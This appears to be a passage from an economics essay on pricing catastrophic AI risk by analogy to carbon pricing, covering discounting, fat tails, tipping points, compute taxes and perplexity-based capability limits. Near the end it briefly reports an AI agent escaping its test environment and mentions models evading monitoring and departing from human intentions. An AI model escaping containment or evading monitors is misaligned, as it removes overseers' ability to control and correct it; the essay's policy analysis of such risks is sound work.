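Impatience cannot explain a gap of this size. For a life saved ten years from now to be worth only a sixth to a tenth as much as one saved today, ρ would have to be 20% to 26% a year, several times Nicaragua's. Lack of public support does not explain the gap either, since 60% of American adults in a 2023 Pew survey cited by Chevalier thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and only 9% opposed it. Chevalier suggests that people may find small probabilities hard to judge, or may see extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

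Countries may also hope that others will pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, in line with its lower value of a statistical life, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that slows development gives up income while its rivals can keep developing it. In September 2025, Chevalier noted that Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

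Countries spend substantial sums on some distant dangers. Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, and AI investment at about 1%. Proposals for AI safety usually set a share of the industry's resources instead of a share of national income. Gan reports that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Gan also reports that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of an AI sector worth 1% of GDP would be about 0.33% of GDP, the same as the $100 billion in Jones's slides.

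## Where carbon-pricing methods fail for AI risk

Jones starts from a 1% risk of extinction and asks how much society should spend to reduce it. Carbon pricing starts from an activity, emitting carbon, so that a government can charge emitters for the harm done by each additional tonne. The AI equivalent would be a charge on each additional chip or training run. Nobody can currently calculate that charge, because several steps of the carbon calculation have no counterpart for AI.

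### From one tonne to a price

A rough carbon calculation takes only a few lines. According to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, yearly damage is about 0.35% of world output times the square of the warming in degrees. At 2°C of warming, damage rises at a rate of about 1.4% of output per degree. With world output at $120 trillion, an extra tonne causes about 75 cents of damage a year.

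If that damage lasts forever and grows with the economy at 1.3% a year, its present value is the first year's damage divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. The average country's ρ and η give a discount rate of 4.8%, so the price is $0.75/3.5%, or about $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Step | Carbon | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | One more tonne, the same whoever emits it | One more chip or training run, with many possible uses |
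| Build-up | Concentration in the air, which instruments measure | Capability of the best models, with several rough measures |
| Danger | Temperature, which physics links to concentration | Yearly chance of catastrophe, with no accepted link to capability |
| Harm | Yearly losses, estimated partly from past weather | One loss at an unknown date, with no past cases |
| Sum | Each year's loss, discounted and added | Each year's chance of catastrophe times the loss, discounted and added |

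The carbon column is less certain than it looks. Nobody has observed a modern economy at 4°C of warming, and economists disagree about how much damage it would cause. But they have data for most of the steps in the calculation and can estimate the possible error in each.

For AI, the step from activity to capability partly works. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) says that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, helps forecast how strong the model will be at that stage. The calculation fails at the next step, from capability to danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can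 inspect it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm however careful the company that emits it, but two AI companies could use the same amount of computing power and add very different amounts of risk. A company that used it for safety research might even reduce the risk.

If we knew the effect on risk, the rest of the calculation would be straightforward:

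cost of one more unit = sum over years t of Δh(t) × S(t) × L(t) × D(t)

Here Δh(t) is the increase in the chance of catastrophe in year t, S(t) is the chance that humanity survives until then, L(t) is the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, and D(t) is the discount factor. Survey data on preferences can help estimate L and D, but not Δh.

That gap matters far more than the choice of preferences. If the value of a life is proportional to income, a training run that added an immediate 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction should carry a charge of about $1.4 trillion, while one that added a 1-in-100-million chance should carry a charge of $140 million, a difference of a factor of 10,000. By comparison, replacing American with Nicaraguan preferences changes the value of the lives of people now alive by a factor of about 1.6 for a danger ten years away. The price per training run can't be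 calculated without Δh, but willingness to pay to remove a stated risk can be, because the size of the risk is given.

### Risks too large to value at the margin

A carbon price is a marginal value, so it applies only to changes too small to make society noticeably richer or poorer. Some decisions about AI could change the risk by too much for a marginal value to apply. Suppose society pays a fixed share of consumption every year to remove an immediate risk of extinction. A year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, as in Jones's earlier model of AI and growth, and for simplicity consumption doesn't grow. The marginal method multiplies the risk by six. The last two columns of the table show the most that society would actually give up.

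| Extinction risk removed | Marginal method | Actual, η = 1 | Actual, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| 50% | 300% | 95% | 75% |

The marginal method is accurate in the first two rows, even though the catastrophe kills everyone in every row. Its errors come from the size of the change in risk, not the size of the loss. Above a risk of about 17%, the method implies that society should pay more than its total consumption.

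Martin Weitzman raised a more fundamental problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose there is a 1% chance that climate change halves consumption, and each further halving is half as likely as the one before. With an η of 1.75, each halving makes an extra dollar 3.4 times as valuable. Each further halving therefore adds 1.7 times as much as the one before to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, which makes that expected value infinite. Probability distributions like this one, in which extreme outcomes become unlikely slowly, are called fat-tailed.

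With an η of 0.5, each step in this example adds 0.7 times as much as the last, so the total is finite. Weitzman used a fatter tail. He argued that scientists have too little data to determine how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and that allowing for this uncertainty makes the total infinite for any η above zero. He could make the total finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, using a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life, but the result then depended heavily on the minimum he chose.

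Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and a later article that Weitzman's result holds only under special conditions, namely a sufficiently fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. With such a function, society would give up almost everything to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin, though people accept small risks of death every day. He also pointed out that society can learn about a climate disaster as it develops and cut emissions in response.

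Nordhaus's point about utility is convincing for extinction. People's choices about safety imply a large but finite value of life, which Jones puts at 180 years of consumption. Weitzman's problem remains for a catastrophe that leaves survivors in extreme poverty, which the standard utility function can rate as far worse than death. Nordhaus's point about learning is weaker for AI. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers must align a transformative AI on the first critical try, because people could not correct it once it had taken control.

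Dong and colleagues leave fat tails and tipping points out of their survey-based carbon prices. They are confident that adding them would not affect how the price depends on ρ and η, but the fat-tail argument also casts doubt on this. In their model, a higher η normally lowers the carbon price, whereas in the example above, raising η from 0.5 to 1.75 makes the value of a future dollar infinite.

### More than one catastrophe

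Economists can usually assess policies one at a time and approve those whose benefits exceed their costs. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this method can fail when the policies prevent catastrophes.

Suppose η is 2 and society faces two unrelated dangers, each of which could permanently reduce consumption. Suppose also that society would give up 20% of its consumption forever to remove either danger alone, so removing one is as good as having 25% more consumption. In Martin and Pindyck's model, removing both is as good as having 50% more, so society would give up 33% of its consumption to remove both, which is less than the 40% you get by adding the two separate amounts.

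Suppose removing each danger costs 18% of consumption. Either project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since 1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025, a gain of 2.5%. But doing both gives 1.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 1.009, a gain of only 0.9%, so society should remove only one danger. Removing the first makes the future richer on average, which lowers the value of removing the second. And after paying for the first, society loses more welfare from the second payment.

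This example cannot simply be extended to extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that Martin and Pindyck treat every catastrophe as equivalent to losing a fixed share of consumption, so rich and poor societies would give up the same share to prevent it. Extinction risks can also interact in the opposite way, because other dangers shorten the future that prevention saves. Suppose two dangers each bring a 1% yearly chance of extinction, on top of 0.1% from other causes. At the average country's ρ, removing one adds 6 discounted years, and then removing the other adds nearly 11. With a ρ of zero, the gains are 43 and 909 years.

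Jones suggests including other extinction risks in the discount factor, and expects them to make little difference if they are small. This is reasonable for his calculation, which looks ten years ahead and counts only people now alive. But a patient planner who counts future generations cannot put a value on AI safety without first deciding what society will do about pandemics and nuclear war.

### Growth from the same technology

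One more tonne of carbon dioxide has almost no effect on economic growth, so climate economists can choose a growth forecast first and discount the damage afterwards. With AI, the decision under assessment may itself determine the growth rate. At the 30% growth in Growiec and Prettner's model, the average country's parameters give a Ramsey rate of

2.51% + 1.75 × 30% = 55%

At that rate, a $1 million loss ten years from now has a present value of about $4,100. Without the AI, growth of 1.75% gives a discount rate of 5.6% and a present value of about $573,000. An analyst could therefore make the same loss look trivial or serious by choosing a different growth forecast.

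Averaging the growth forecasts would undervalue the loss, just as averaging people's discount rates does. Suppose annual growth is equally likely to be 30% or zero. A dollar in ten years is worth 0.4 cents today if the boom happens and 78 cents if it doesn't, so its expected value is 39 cents. But if the loss can occur only without the boom, for example because an AI disaster destroys industry but leaves survivors, the right figure is 78 cents. The analyst has to discount each loss along the growth path on which it would occur.

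The 55% rate applies only to lost income, since growth largely cancels out when the loss is human life. The rate may also never get that high. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that energy supplies, electricity grids, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could slow growth, though they assume that enough investment would overcome them. At 5% growth, the rate would be 11%.

### Climate models with tipping points

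Some climate economists include tipping points in their models rather than assuming smooth and predictable damage. These tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, may occur at random and cannot be reversed. Economists use these models to price the same kind of event as an AI catastrophe.

We can add a tipping point to the calculation behind the $21 carbon price. Suppose each degree of warming above 1°C adds 0.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that permanently destroys 10% of output. The present value of that loss is about $340 trillion. Emitting one tonne raises the yearly chance of the event by about 1 in 900 trillion, an expected loss of 39 cents a year until the event happens. The present value of these yearly losses is about $10, which raises the carbon price to about $31.

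Thomas Lontzek, Yongyang Cai and colleagues built a much more detailed model in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy* (2015). Even on conservative assumptions, a possible tipping point raised today's optimal carbon tax by about 50%, and a fast, severe one raised it by more than 200%. The extra tax grew about half as fast as the rest of the tax. They concluded that the effective discount rate is much lower for tipping points than for ordinary damage. This is another reason to doubt that models can safely leave tipping points out.

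Models like this need an estimate of how the chance of tipping rises with temperature. No historical record gives it directly, so economists have turned to expert judgement. In 2009, a team led by Elmar Kriegler published a survey in which climate scientists estimated the probability of several tipping points under low, medium and high warming. Comparing the estimates across warming levels shows how much each extra degree adds to the risk.

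Surveys of AI researchers usually collect estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe. The median answers of 5% and 10% in the survey that Jones cites don't show how the danger would change if models became slightly more capable. Survey designers could instead ask for the probability at several levels of capability, with and without particular safeguards. Economists could use the answers to estimate a rough Δh and then calculate a price. The answers would deserve less confidence than Kriegler's, because climate scientists can study past climates and physical models of ice sheets, but AI researchers have no past AI takeover to study.

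### Models of technology and extinction

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the extinction hazard as a function of technology. In their simplest version, each level of technology has its own yearly hazard, and humanity passes through every level once. If the dangerous levels carry a hazard of 1% a year and take 50 years to pass, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving them. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78%. If technology stops advancing during that period, extinction is eventually certain. In this model, a unit of progress can lower the total risk, so the right policy might be to subsidize progress rather than tax it.

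They then let society trade consumption for safety. Technology A sets the most that society can consume, and society chooses to consume a share x of it. The yearly hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than α. With an α of 1 and a β of 2, doubling A doubles the hazard if x stays the same. If society also halves x, it consumes as much as before, but the hazard falls to half its original level. As people get richer, they give up a larger share of consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. If utility curves strongly enough, which means a high enough η, the hazard first rises and then falls towards zero, fast enough that humanity may survive indefinitely.

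The case for speed depends on all technology advancing together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which AI or another dangerous technology accelerates but safety measures improve at a fixed pace. With one set of numbers that fits this example, the chance of long-term survival falls from 14% to zero. If the danger comes from each new experiment rather than from time spent at a dangerous level of technology, speed makes no difference, but stopping would help. A company that buys more AI chips does not speed up vaccine research or arms control by the same amount, so the example with fixed-pace safety improvements seems closer to the decisions an AI tax would influence.

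In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast industries should adopt a powerful technology whose dangers society is still discovering. They find that adoption should be gradual when the harm may be irreversible, because waiting gives society time to learn. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. They also find that a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally cannot produce the best pattern of adoption. A uniform charge on computing power has this weakness, since a hospital that analyses scans pays as much per chip as a company that trains an AI to design other AIs.

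None of these models can produce a price per chip. "Technology" in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has no countable unit to tax, and they chose the form of the hazard function to illustrate an argument rather than to fit data.

### Taxing chips or computing power

Governments could tax AI chips fairly easily, because chips are physical goods with few makers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists two kinds of chip tax, one on computer equipment and one on chip imports or exports. Its stated aims for AI taxes include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and limiting the power of large companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The revenue would pay for housing, infrastructure and care work if AI caused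 mass unemployment. A tax that suits these aims could be badly matched to catastrophic risk. Under a token tax, for example, a chatbot that answers millions of simple questions could be taxed far more than a dangerous model that does most of its damage with very few tokens.

A tax on computing power would fall closer to the source of the danger, but the amount of computing power needed for a given capability keeps changing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR as saying that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If the amount needed for a given capability halves every year, a tax per unit of computing would have to double every year to keep the charge for that capability constant.

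A tax on all computing would also make safety research more expensive. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to separate capabilities research from safety research, so that a limit can be set on the computing power companies use to improve AI. Their definition must slow progress even if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and experts must be able to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything AI companies do would meet both requirements, but would give them no reason to shift computing power to safety. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some safety work and outside use of models, but would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. A tax proportional to harm would require measuring how much each activity contributes to progress, which they don't claim to do.

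### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI has proposed measuring the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of either mean better predictions. In carbon pricing, perplexity would correspond to the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, because it measures the accumulated result, whatever combination of chips and better methods produced it.

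Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to capability, using perplexity as a shared measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

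Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but raised three objections. The most basic is that perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems through rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the scores he cites from Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

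Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

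Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would not prevent. Across 19 published models that anyone can run, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range from 35% to 75% of the original speed. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the companies in the data had no cap to work around. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' unpublished models.

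Kaplan recommends also tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. These measures are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is. But even a perfect measure of capability, like a temperature reading in carbon pricing, would not be enough to set a price. That also requires a damage function, which here would give the risk added by each point of capability.

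A government could instead charge developers for risk itself, as assessed by independent evaluators. If lives are valued in proportion to income, the charge would be $14 billion for a 1-in-a-million chance of immediate extinction and $14 trillion for a 1-in-1,000 chance. To set the charge, evaluators would need to be able to tell these two risks apart reliably.

### Prices and limits

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the standard rule for choosing between a price and a limit when a regulator does not know what it will cost companies to comply. A price works better if each extra unit does about the same harm, and a limit works better if the harm from each extra unit rises steeply. Carbon dioxide fits the first case over short periods. A year's world emissions of about 40 billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.02°C, so the last tonne of the year does almost the same harm as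 the first.

AI could fit either case, depending on what the regulator knows. Suppose companies value their first unit of extra capability at about 10 and each later unit at 1 less than the one before. The regulator knows that these values could all be 2 higher or 2 lower, with equal probability. Capability beyond some threshold causes a catastrophe with a loss of 100.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 units, each extra unit has a 5% chance of crossing it and so causes an expected harm of 5. A tax of 5 per unit then leads companies to build either 3 or 7 units, depending on how much they value them, and each is the right amount in its case. A fixed limit of 5 units would be too loose when the right amount is 3 and too strict when it is 7.

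Now suppose the regulator knows that the threshold is at 6 units. A limit of 6 is right in both cases. With a tax of 4, companies would build 6 units on average, but they would build either 4 or 8, so they would cause the catastrophe half the time. A tax of 6 would prevent the catastrophe, but half the time companies would stop at 2 units and lose the benefit of four more safe ones. Even that tax would fail to prevent the catastrophe if companies valued capability slightly more than the regulator thought possible.

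A limit is therefore better when regulators can recognise a dangerous threshold before companies cross it. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which evaluators can at least test. Kaplan wants humans to oversee any recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's five principles for legislation include risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These proposals all set limits or procedures rather than a price on risk.

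Competition is another reason for a shared limit. OpenAI reported that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause had a "real competitive cost". A tax would apply to its rivals too, but a company that expects enormous profits from being first might pay it and continue. However, a limit's effectiveness depends on what it measures. A limit on perplexity, for example, would still let companies advance through reinforcement learning.

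Governments could use both a moderate tax for dangers they cannot locate and a firm limit where they have found one. They could set the limit without putting a money value on human survival, but deciding how long to wait before raising it would still require weighing safety against the benefits people lose in the meantime.
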